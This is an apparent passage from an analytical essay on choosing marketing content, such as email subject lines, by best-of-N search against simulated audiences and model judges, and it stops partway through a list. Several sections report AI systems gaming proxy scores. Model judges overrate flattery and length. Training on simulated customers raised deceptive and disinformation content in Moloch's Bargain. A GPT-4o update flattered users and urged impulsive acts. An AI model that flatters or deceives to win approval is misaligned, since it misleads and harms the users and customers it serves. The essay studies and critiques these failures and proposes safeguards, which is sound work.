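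The same language model then judged the ideas in a five-round tournament. In each round, it compared ideas with similar numbers of wins, and the one it preferred gained a point. Each round roughly halves the number of unbeaten ideas, so about six of 200 win all five. The researchers took 49 top-ranked ideas, an average of seven per topic. Although the search started from 4,000 ideas, it was therefore only about as selective as picking the best of 30.

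Before using this judge, the researchers tested it on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Given an accepted and a rejected paper, it picked the accepted one in 71.4% of pairs. On the study's own ideas, it agreed with expert reviewers only 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time, so no judge could have agreed with them very often.

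The drop from 71.4% to 53.3% partly reflects the problem seen in Meta's test. Many of the ideas had already passed the judge's own tournament, so the judge had less basis for telling them apart. The test was also small, since the reported percentages fit a sample of about 60 ideas, which gives a margin of error of around 13 points either way.

One of the researchers also chose 49 of the generated ideas, only 17 of which the judge had chosen. Expert reviewers gave the researcher's selection an average overall score of 5.34 out of 10 and the judge's 4.85, while ideas written by human researchers got 4.68. The study had no random selection of generated ideas, so it can't show whether the judge's selection was better than a random one.

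Even the experts' scores were predictions, since nobody had tried the ideas. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea. AI had generated 24 of the ideas, and humans had written the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and could not change the core method. New reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished work. The table gives average scores out of 10.

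| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. With so few projects, the final differences were not statistically significant, but the larger drop in scores for AI ideas was significant on every measure.

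The winner's curse does not fully explain this fall. It would explain why the model judge's favourites turn out worse than the model scored them. But the scores in the table come from human reviewers who took no part in the tournament, so they should not systematically overrate its winners unless they tend to make the same mistakes as the model. One plausible shared mistake is being impressed by proposals that sound exciting and leave out practical difficulties. In the first study, reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility.

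In the shop's case, people who rate a subject line in a survey are more like the reviewers reading a proposal than the customers who open the email and decide whether to buy.

### How large the searches have been

The table lists the main tests. For reinforcement learning there is no N, because the writer itself changes.

| Test | Candidates | Scorer | Human measure | Compared with | Difference |
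|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 10 per run, 40 finalists | Reward model, past A/B tests | Email opens | Best of 10 human emails | +45.1% for the best finalist |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 12 or 20 per reply | Reward model, changes of opinion | Change of opinion | Same models without selection | +2.32 points (Llama), +0.63 (leading developers) |
| *Creative4U* | Up to 100 | Model trained on annotators' judgments | Clicks | Random candidates | +7.07% |
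| Liu and colleagues | 30 | Prompted audience | Ratings | Average candidate | +0.7 points out of 10 |
| Jiang and colleagues | None | Reward model, clicks | Clicks | Imitation model | +6.7% |
| Si and colleagues | 4,000, about 200 distinct | Prompted judge | Expert reviews | Human ideas | +0.2 points out of 10 |

Only two of these tests used a prompted scorer to choose among candidates. One had 30 candidates, and the other did not compare the selected ideas with unselected ones. No published study appears to have raised N into the thousands against a prompted audience and measured real people's reactions at several values of N. Newer work on persuasion still uses simulated listeners, and *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that simulated responses may not match those of real people.

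In the invented example where the winner's real open rate falls from 23% at N = 1,000 to 22% at N = 60,000, such an experiment would need about 220,000 recipients, less than a twentieth of the number in Meta's main email test. Testing one winner per search size would prove little, because winners of different searches vary in appeal, by a standard deviation of about 1.7 points in the normal model with a correlation of 0.5. With 64 separate searches of each size and about 1,700 recipients for each winner, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

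Scoring the candidates would cost more, because a panel of 935 personas would have to produce about 3.6 billion ratings to cover the 3.8 million lines in the 64 larger searches.

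## What the winning content tends to exploit

A subject line that comes top in a large search may simply be good. But a high proxy score can also hide one of three problems:

- The simulator favours something that customers ignore. "A thoughtfully curated selection, just for you" might score well for its polish without getting any extra opens.
- The simulator and the customers share a weakness. "There is a problem with your order" would get many opens, but it deceives people if nothing is wrong.
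- Customers respond well at first and regret it later. "Final hours: everything must go" may sell a lot of coats that customers send back the next month.

Only the first problem is an error in the simulator. In the other two, the simulator correctly predicts how customers will react, but that reaction is a poor guide to what the shop or its customers want.

### What model judges overvalue

Jung and An's untrained model, which favoured question marks although readers tended to avoid them, had a bias of the first kind. Another common bias is a preference for longer texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's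 length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the preference may be justified, since a longer summary can cover more of the article, but no people judged the summaries to check this.

People favour longer texts too, so a simulated audience's length bias is an error only to the extent that it differs from theirs. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of AI systems that hold spoken conversations, reports a length bias of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people. The bias also varies between models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired answers with padded versions nearly three times as long. Llama 3.3 chose the padded version more often than the short one, by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the short version more often, by 12 points.

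Formatting had an even stronger effect. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the gap is clear only for the models closest to 97%.

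Even a subject line, which is too short for bullet points, can flatter the reader. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature at a time, such as flattery, jargon or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Language models prompted to act as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

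Reward models did not favor flattery more than people did, but they overrated jargon and vague claims. On those two features, their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half the pairs, which is worse than guessing. The jargon bias may come from their training data, where human raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. The reward models apparently amplified this slight preference into a strong one.

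A large search can make a moderate bias decisive. Suppose 10% of the generated lines flatter the reader, and flattery adds one standard deviation to a line's score but nothing to its real appeal. If scores are otherwise normally distributed, the top-scoring line will be a flattering one nearly 30% of the time in a search of ten lines and about 70% of the time in a search of 1,000.

Simulators also undervalue some of what persuades people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed their mind. Eight models played the original poster and judged 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one unsuccessful, reading each reply separately. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and agreed with each other considerably more than with people. Replies that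 introduced new vocabulary were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A simulator with these biases would pass over a fresh or moving subject line in favour of a familiar one.

### A taste for model-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed language models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by GPT-4, and asked which product they would recommend. The models chose GPT-4's version 89% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific abstracts (78% for models, 61% for people) and film summaries (70% and 58%). The human figures come from only 13 raters, who could also say they had no preference, and the models are now several generations old.

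*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found a similar bias with newer writing models. It used 100 stories by people and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters gave the two groups similar average scores for novelty, 3.03 and 3.18 out of 5, while a model judge gave the human stories 4.20 and the AI stories 4.90. The judge also gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, so its creativity scores could not be used to pick a winner among them.

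If one model writes all 1,000 subject lines, a simulator's bias toward model-written text doesn't affect which line wins, because every line gets the same bonus. The bias matters when those lines compete with a copywriter's. A simulator like the models in Laurito and colleagues' study would lead the shop to replace the copywriter's line even if customers preferred it.

People sometimes prefer the model's writing. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants chose AI-written adverts over human ones 59.1% of the time. The preference can also depend on who is judging. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), trained writers and prompted language models both imitated well-known authors. Expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases, while lay judges preferred the AI writing. A simulator that correctly predicts what a shop's customers prefer could therefore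 be wrong about the readers of a literary magazine.

### Training on simulated customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* examined whether a model that learns to please a simulated audience also becomes more deceptive. The experiment had five steps:

1. A language model with 8 billion parameters, either Qwen3 or Llama 3.1, wrote two messages about each of 1,024 products, election candidates or news stories. The prompts told it to stay faithful to the source.
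2. GPT-4o mini played 20 different people, who read both messages, gave their thoughts and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the writer to imitate the message that the majority chose. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the writer also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.
4. The original and trained models wrote about 1,024 new items, and the simulated audience chose between their messages.
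5. GPT-4o checked both models' messages for deception and other harmful content.

Each choice in step 2 is only a best-of-two selection, but the training builds the audience's preferences into the writer.

According to the paper's summary, each gain came with an increase in harmful content. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

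These successes were measured on simulated audiences, not in real sales, votes or likes. The 6.3% figure means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The prompt told each customer to buy one of two products, so total sales could not rise even in the simulation. The customers were not typical shoppers either, since one of the personas was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

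The summary's figures for sales and elections also combine results from different training runs. The table shows success and harm within the same run.

| Run | Win rate over original model | Content flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, imitation only | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
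| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen, imitation only | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Qwen, imitation only | 52.4% | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is a rise from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to attribute to chance. The flagged share rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of content, which is better evidence than most of the individual increases. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell under both training methods.

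When demographic profiles replaced the personas' biographies, misrepresentation and populism again rose on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

### How the study measured deception

GPT-4o's checks were cruder than their names suggest. "Disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source text, so it included true figures from elsewhere and missed false claims without numbers. To detect populism, GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate may use sincerely. For sales, it judged whether a pitch encouraged or excused conduct likely to count as unfair or deceptive, a criterion whose wording was based on US consumer law.

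Human evaluators labelled 20 messages for each of the five checks. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 in four checks and on 16 in the check for unsafe encouragement. Samples this small can't measure rare errors. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, over a third of the 2.60% it flagged would be mistakes. But it would presumably make such mistakes with both the original and the trained model, so they don't readily explain an increase.

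Some of the trained models' messages contained invented details. One pitch described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, where the article said at least 78. The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the sources, so an invented detail could win a vote with no penalty for being false. Real shoppers often can't check such details either until the product arrives.

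Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, but this doesn't show that deception worked on them. The human test covered only 49 products, so if 2.60% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, it would have included about one misleading pitch. Most of the gain with real people therefore probably came from other changes in the writing. Similarly, in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, selection made replies less accurate, but the false claims did not seem to explain why the replies persuaded people. Optimization can make content more deceptive even when the deception contributes little to its success.

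### When people like it at first

In the best-known case of misplaced approval, the approval came from real users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and began withdrawing it four days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

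OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, offline evaluations were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' response. The full release was on Friday, and by Sunday the company could see from feedback and early usage that something was wrong.

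In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it was improving how it measures usefulness over time, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

This is weaker evidence of regret than it may seem, because OpenAI published no figures from the A/B tests and its accounts don't show that the people who liked the model at first changed their minds. The complaints may have come from other users. Many users may also have gone on enjoying the flattery without noticing that it harmed them. A simulated audience might not have flagged the problem either, since the prompted judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test often chose flattering answers.

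### How an experimenter can tell the cases apart

To find out why a line scores well, the shop can test it against the same line without the suspect feature, such as flattery. It then needs three measurements: the score from a second simulator not used in the search, the immediate response of real customers, and their behaviour over the following weeks, such as returns and unsubscribes. The table shows what to expect from the version with the feature.

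| Why the line scores well | Second simulator | Immediate human response | Delayed human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of one simulator | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Error that simulators share | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Weakness that people never notice | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Something that people later regret | Gain | Gain | Loss |
| Real appeal | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Content with a weakness that people never notice gets the same results as content with real appeal. If a shop advertises its permanent price as a limited offer and customers never find out, they may keep buying happily. To catch this, someone has to check the claim against the facts.

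The second simulator is the cheapest of the three measurements, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed data from Laurito and colleagues, in which five models had each judged texts by all five. Models chose their own texts only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the overall pattern, which could be chance. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Switching to a judge from another developer would therefore have repeated the mistake.

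A second simulator is more useful if it lacks the bias the shop suspects in the first. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that one of the four judges it examined, Skywork, did not share the other three's length bias. If a long line wins with a length-biased simulator and loses with one like Skywork, length is a likely reason for the win.

Delayed effects take many more customers to measure. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, about 2,800 customers per version are enough to detect a rise in opens from 20% to 23%. If 0.2% of recipients normally unsubscribe, detecting a rise to 0.3% takes about 32,000 per version. The shop should send both groups the same emails in the meantime, so that any later difference comes from the subject line being tested. It should also count unsubscriptions among everyone who received each version, not just those who opened it, because the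 two lines may attract different kinds of customers.

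## Safeguards that keep more of the real gain

The easiest safeguard is to choose from fewer candidates. The real gain changes little near its peak, so a shop that stops somewhat early loses little, but it needs real customers' reactions to locate the peak.

### Choosing N with human data

The shop can choose N as follows:

1. For several different emails, it runs separate searches of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 lines.
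2. It sends each winner to a random group of customers.
3. It averages the winners' open rates for each search size and keeps the size with the highest average.
4. It tests fresh winners from searches of that size, because the size that came first probably had some luck.

The result applies only to the writing model, prompt and simulator that the shop tested. The number of emails needed depends on how sharply the gain falls. In the invented open rates used so far, one standard deviation of appeal is about 1.85 percentage points. If the simulator has the one-in-1,000 fault, winners from 100 lines have open rates about two percentage points higher than winners from 1,000. With 30 winners from each pool size and 500 recipients per winner (30,000 emails in total), the shop would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting this difference. Detecting a gentler fall would take many more emails.

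Measuring the simulator's overall correlation with real responses cannot replace such a test. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) trained small reward models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples and used a larger reward model in place of the human. The small models' scores had average rank correlations of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36 with the larger model's. Under the normal model, the gain would keep growing with N at any of these correlations. But when training data were limited, quality fell once N exceeded 32.

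### How much search a scorer's accuracy can support

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why the best N depends on both the generator and the scorer. Suppose true responses run from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they prove that the winner falls short of a good target response by at most

C/N + √(N·ε²).

The coverage coefficient C measures how hard it is for the generator to produce what the user wants. It is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over good responses, where π is the generator's distribution and π* is the distribution the user would like to draw from. If one generated line in 200 is good enough and the user would be happy with any of those, C is 200. A search of 50 lines will then probably contain no good line, however accurate the scorer is. The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger search is more likely to contain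 a good line.

The second term grows with N. In it, ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the lines the generator ordinarily writes. Choosing from N lines can make a given line up to N times as likely to be sent as in a single draw, so a rare scoring error can count up to N times as much.

For example, suppose a simulator predicts every open rate perfectly, except that it overrates one line in 1,000 by 30 percentage points, enough for that line to win any search that includes it. Its average squared error is 30²/1,000 = 0.9, so its root-mean-square error across all lines is just under one point. The table shows how far it overrates the winner.

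| N | Average overrating of the winner | Limit from √(N·ε²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 2.9 points | 9.5 points |
| 1,000 | 19 points | 30 points |

Balancing the two terms gives a best N that grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the scorer's typical error multiplies the best N by only about 1.6. A shop can't use this to calculate its own best N, because it knows neither C nor the constants, and the bound describes the worst case.

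Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases best-of-N falls short of the best achievable guarantee, whatever N is. Again leaving out constants, the best guarantee limits the loss to √(C·ε²), while best-of-N can guarantee only the cube root of C·ε². If C·ε² is 0.001, these limits are about 0.03 and 0.1. If no good response is much rarer under the generator than under π*, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible.

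### Limiting how strongly any line is favoured

The underlying difficulty is that N does two jobs in best-of-N. Raising it finds better lines, and it also makes the selection trust extreme scores more. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It has a second setting, β, that limits how strongly the selection can favour any line:

1. Generate N lines and score them.
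2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over all N lines equals β.
3. Give each line the weight max(0, score − λ)/β, so that lines below the cut-off get zero.
4. Go through the lines in random order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and use the first one accepted.

Suppose that, of ten lines, one scores 0.9, another scores 0.8, and the other eight score 0.5 each. With β = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.6, and the method aims to pick the top line 60% of the time and the second line 40%. With β = 0.2, the cut-off drops to 0.37, the top line's share falls to 26.5%, and the eight lines that scored 0.5 get 52% between them.

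With a cut-off of 0.6, β = 0.05 and a maximum score of 1, no line can have a weight above 8, so none can be more than eight times as likely to be selected as in a single draw. If a fault in the simulator affects one line in 1,000, the affected lines would then win at most about 0.8% of selections, however many lines the shop generates, compared with 63% in plain best-of-1,000. The cap also reduces the gain when the simulator has no such fault. Under the normal model with r = 0.5, the average gain is then no more than 0.8 standard deviations, half that of plain best-of-1,000.

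Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on maths and science questions with known answers, using N = 8,192. With the smallest of four reward models, plain best-of-N answered school maths problems correctly 5.6% less often than a single unselected answer, and InferenceTimePessimism did so 0.9% more often. With the two largest reward models, plain best-of-N did slightly better. Across 12 combinations of task and reward model, InferenceTimePessimism scored higher in eight, though many differences were not statistically significant. These results also use the best β for each case, which someone without the right answers would have to guess.

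### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar lines

InferenceTimePessimism treats all high scores with the same suspicion. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative and lower only the scores of candidates that look unfamiliar. Their method, called caution, works in three steps:

1. Take the reward model's internal representation of many ordinary responses, and train a small second network to predict it.
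2. For each new candidate, measure how badly the second network's prediction misses. A large error suggests that the candidate is unlike the ordinary responses.
3. Subtract a multiple of this error from the candidate's score, and pick the highest result.

The training needs prompts and generated responses but no human labels, and the method adds about as much work per candidate as scoring it again. But it requires access to the scorer's internals, so a team can't apply it directly to a prompted model accessed through a company's API.

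At N = 512, caution raised the share of school maths problems answered correctly from 71.5% to 81.1%. Most of that improvement didn't require the reward model, since picking the most familiar answer and ignoring its score got 80.3% right. On two harder sets of problems, familiarity alone beat familiarity combined with the score, by 22.1% to 11.0% on one of them. Correct solutions to maths problems may well resemble each other, which would make a typical answer likely to be correct, but a typical subject line is only average.

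Jinnai and colleagues' own remedy, regularized best-of-N, measures familiarity by comparing the candidates with each other. It picks the line with the highest value of

score + β × average similarity to the other candidates,

where similarity comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. With β = 0 this is ordinary best-of-N, and with a very large β it picks the most central candidate. It works with any scorer, including a persona panel.

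The reward models in the main test had average rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with the reward model that stood in for people. The method beat plain best-of-N in most settings, with up to 128 candidates. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the scorer and the task, so a user has to tune it. Jinnai and colleagues found that about ten prompts were enough for tuning, but a reward model judged the results. A shop that tuned β on ten emails would also have to account for random variation in its open rates.

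Jinnai and colleagues tested their method only against other models and acknowledge that a human evaluation would be desirable. The main tests of InferenceTimePessimism and caution checked whether answers were correct, which is a firmer standard but provides little evidence about persuasion. All three methods rely on errors being largest for unusual texts. If 10% of the generated lines flatter the reader and the simulator overrates flattery, those lines are too common to count as unusual. A penalty for being unusual can also remove a fresh line that customers would have liked.

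### Sorting uses into trust, correct or walk away

Human data can also correct the simulator's answers directly. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, first ask whether correction makes sense. A panel can represent the wrong customers, or it can give the wrong answers for the right customers. Giving some personas more weight can fix the first problem but not the second. Their procedure starts with the cheapest checks:

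1. **Overlap.** Compare the personas with the real customer list and reweight them to match it. If the reweighted panel is worth less than 1% of its original size, walk away. Above 10%, continue.
2. Have several language models play the panel and compare how they rank the customer groups. A rank correlation below 0.5 between any two models means walking away, and one above 0.8 is reassuring.
3. **Calibration.** Survey some real customers and check, within each group, how much real answers rise when simulated answers rise by one point. This slope should be near 1, and a negative slope means walking away.
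4. If the answers need correcting, check that the records allow it.

The first two checks can rule a panel out, but only human answers can justify trusting it. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and the paper applies them inconsistently. In one place it treats a slope between 0.5 and 1.5 as grounds for trust, but in a worked example a slope of 0.73 needs correction.

Whether to trust a simulated audience depends on the target population. In one dataset, simulated copies of 2,058 people said they would buy a grocery product 43.1% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the people themselves. The slopes ran from 0.80 to 0.93, high enough to trust the simulation, but they fell to between 0.21 and 0.28 for a firm that targeted only high-income customers.

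The correction uses a statistical model to predict every invited customer's answer from their traits and the simulated answer. It then adjusts the average prediction for the errors among those who replied. If only a quarter of some group replied, each reply from that group counts four times. The correction requires a record of everyone invited, some chance of a reply from everyone, and no link between replying and the answer beyond what the recorded traits explain. When Tigre and Souto simulated people whose willingness to reply depended on their answer, the 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. They withdrew an earlier version of their correction after finding that its key term cancelled out algebraically.

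An email test largely avoids the problem of missing replies, because the shop decides at random who receives a subject line and records an unopened email as an outcome. But the method corrects averages, and Tigre and Souto leave product rankings to future work. A shop can use the method to estimate an open rate, but not to pick the best of 1,000 subject lines.

### Making a human test cheaper

Another use of simulated answers is to reduce the number of people a test needs. In *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon build on a method called prediction-powered inference, which estimates a line's response as

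human average + λ × (simulated average for untested customers − simulated average for tested customers).

Suppose 1,000 customers receive an email with a given subject line and 21% open it, while their personas predicted 25%. For 5,000 other customers, the personas predict 24%. The tested group was apparently a little more likely to open emails than usual, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate drops by half of that one-point difference, to 20.5%. If the personas overpredict opens by the same amount in both groups, the error cancels when the two predictions are subtracted. The method chooses λ from the data, moving it towards zero if the predictions are useless.

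The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between each customer's predicted and real response. With five untested customers for every tested one, the required sample shrinks by a fraction of about ρ²/1.2. A correlation of 0.6 saves 30%. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of about 0.27 for individual survey answers, which would save only 6%.

If the simulator predicts only which of two versions will win, the test can require less evidence for that result and more for the opposite one. For example, it can allow a false-positive rate of 3.75% in the predicted direction and 1.25% in the other, which keeps the total at 5%. At 80% power, the test then needs about 12% fewer people when the prediction is right and 21% more when it is wrong. The simulator has to be right more than about 63% of the time to reduce the average number of people needed. At the 70% that Hut and Masoero measured on Amazon's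 past tests, the test would need about 2% fewer people on average.

Benomar and colleagues tried both approaches on ratings of films, jokes, music and books, and reduced sample sizes by up to 30%. Predictions of direction helped with films but could make results worse with jokes, where they were less accurate. The ratings came from existing datasets, not live A/B tests.

### Extending a test from a tenth of the regions

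Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, used a small human sample to correct a simulated experiment. Amazon had added a feature to its same-day delivery option in some US regions, and the share of orders using that option had fallen by 0.6 percentage points. The researchers worked as if they had results from only 10% of the regions. They had a language model play thousands of customers choosing delivery options for past orders, then weighted the combinations of persona and order so that the simulated shares matched the real ones in those regions. They then applied the learned weighting to the other 90%.

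| Source | Effect on same-day share (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Real customers, 10% of regions | −57 ± 27 |
| Real customers, other 90% | −60 ± 9 |
| Simulation with learned weights, other 90% | −65 ± 10 |
| Simulation with a different correction, other 90% | −39 ± 9 |

Amazon would have needed about seven times as many regions to narrow the margin from 27 to 10 with real customers alone. But in the last row, a correction model that adjusted each simulated choice separately gave an equally narrow margin around an answer that was a third too small. The margins account for the small amount of human data, but not for the possibility that the correction has the wrong form. Telling which model to believe required the other 90% of the real results.

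In a second study, on choices between online stores, Zhang and colleagues found that raw model choices alone estimated customers' preferences slightly less accurately than a 10% human sample. Adding the raw choices to the human sample reduced the error, and correcting the choices before adding them reduced it about twice as much.

In the delivery experiment, the human data came from the same change whose effect the simulation then predicted. A shop that did the same for subject lines would have to send every candidate to some customers, which it can do for a short list but not for 1,000 lines.

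### When personas can replace a field experiment

In *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (Kang, 2026), the task is to compare methods, such as two ways of prompting a model to write subject lines. Kang proves that, from the method's point of view, replacing people with personas is equivalent to switching to another human population exactly when two conditions hold:

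- Aggregate-only observation means that the method sees only the panel's overall score, with no individual ratings or comments.
- Under method-blind evaluation, the score depends only on the submitted text, and not on who or what produced it.

The version of the *Moloch's Bargain* experiment that trained the writer on the simulated customers' thoughts would break the first condition. A judge that had information about which lines came from the company's favourite system could break the second. A judge that scores model-written text higher because of its style would not break the second condition, since its scores depend only on the text.

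These conditions do not make the personas' preferences match those of real customers. Kang compares switching from real customers to personas to moving a test from New York to Jakarta, where the same method can legitimately get a different score. The proof therefore gives a shop no reason to expect that its own customers will like what the personas prefer.

Kang also gives a rule for the size of the panel. If individual ratings have a standard deviation σ and two lines' average ratings differ by Δ, then

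L ≥ (4σ²/Δ²) · log(1/p)

independent persona ratings per line keep the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order below p. With σ = 2 on a ten-point scale, a difference of 0.1 and p = 5%, that is about 4,800 ratings. This ensures only that the ranking reflects the panel's own preference, including any shared error.

### Sending a slate to real customers

A simulator too inaccurate to pick the best line may still be accurate enough to pick a shortlist. Suppose its scores for 1,000 lines have a correlation of 0.5 with real people's responses under the normal model, and the shop tests the top 30 on people.

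The top 3% of lines have an average score 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. Half of that lead is real, so the slate's average appeal is 1.13. The lines on the slate still differ a lot, because the simulator has not selected on the part of their appeal that it misses. The standard deviation of their real appeal is 0.88, compared with 1 among all lines. The best of 30 normal draws is on average 2.04 standard deviations above their mean, so a human test without error would find a line worth

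1.13 + 0.88 × 2.04 ≈ 2.9.

The simulator's top pick would be worth only 1.6, while an error-free test of all 1,000 lines would yield 3.24. The slate closes about four fifths of that gap with 3% of the testing.

Real tests have errors. If τ² is the variance of the error in each line's measured response, in the same units, the line that does best in the test has an expected appeal of

1.13 + 2.04 × 0.78/√(0.78 + τ²),

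where 0.78 is the variance of real appeal within the slate. With 1,000 recipients per line and open rates around 20%, the typical error is 1.3 percentage points, which makes τ² about 0.47. In the table, the average line gets 20%.

| Design | True gain (standard deviations) | Open rate of the chosen line |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's top pick, no human test | 1.6 | 23.0% |
| 30 random lines, error-free test | 2.0 | 23.8% |
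| Top 30, 200 recipients each | 2.0 | 23.8% |
| Top 30, 1,000 recipients each | 2.6 | 24.7% |
| Top 30, 5,000 recipients each | 2.8 | 25.3% |
| Top 30, error-free test | 2.9 | 25.4% |
| All 1,000, error-free test | 3.2 | 26.0% |

Testing each line on even 200 recipients, 6,000 in total, improves on the simulator's own choice. An accurate test of 30 random lines also beats the simulator's choice, so a shop is better off with such a test alone than with the simulator alone.

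A longer slate spreads the same recipients more thinly, so it is not always better. With 30,000 recipients in total, slates of 10 and 30 lines both give a gain of about 2.6, while a slate of 100 gives 2.2. A longer slate is safer if the simulator is less accurate than expected. In Meta's email test, for example, the ranker had placed the eventual winner 19th, so a slate of 10 would have missed it.

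A slate also limits the damage from the one-in-1,000 fault. Among the top 30 of 1,000 lines, the faulty line typically takes up one place and loses the human test, so the gain stays at about 2.9 instead of vanishing. This protection fails in a search of 30,000 lines, which would include about 30 faulty ones, enough to fill the slate. The shop can avoid this by splitting the 30,000 lines into 30 separate searches and testing the 30 winners. About 19 would be faulty, but the best of the other 11 would still be worth about 3.0 in an error-free test.

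### Validating on winners

A slate test overstates its winner's open rate because of the winner's curse. With 1,000 recipients per line, the winner among the 30 lines will show an average open rate of about 26.3%, while its real rate is 24.7%. Testing the winner again on a new group of recipients gives the shop an unbiased figure.

The shop should validate the simulator on winning lines as well as random ones, because a random sample rarely includes the lines the simulator badly overrates, while a large search tends to select them. The simulator that overrated one line in 1,000 by 30 points has a typical error of under one point on random lines, but it overrates the winner from 1,000 lines by 19 points on average.

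The shop can do this in four steps:

1. Run separate searches of the size it plans to use, for different emails.
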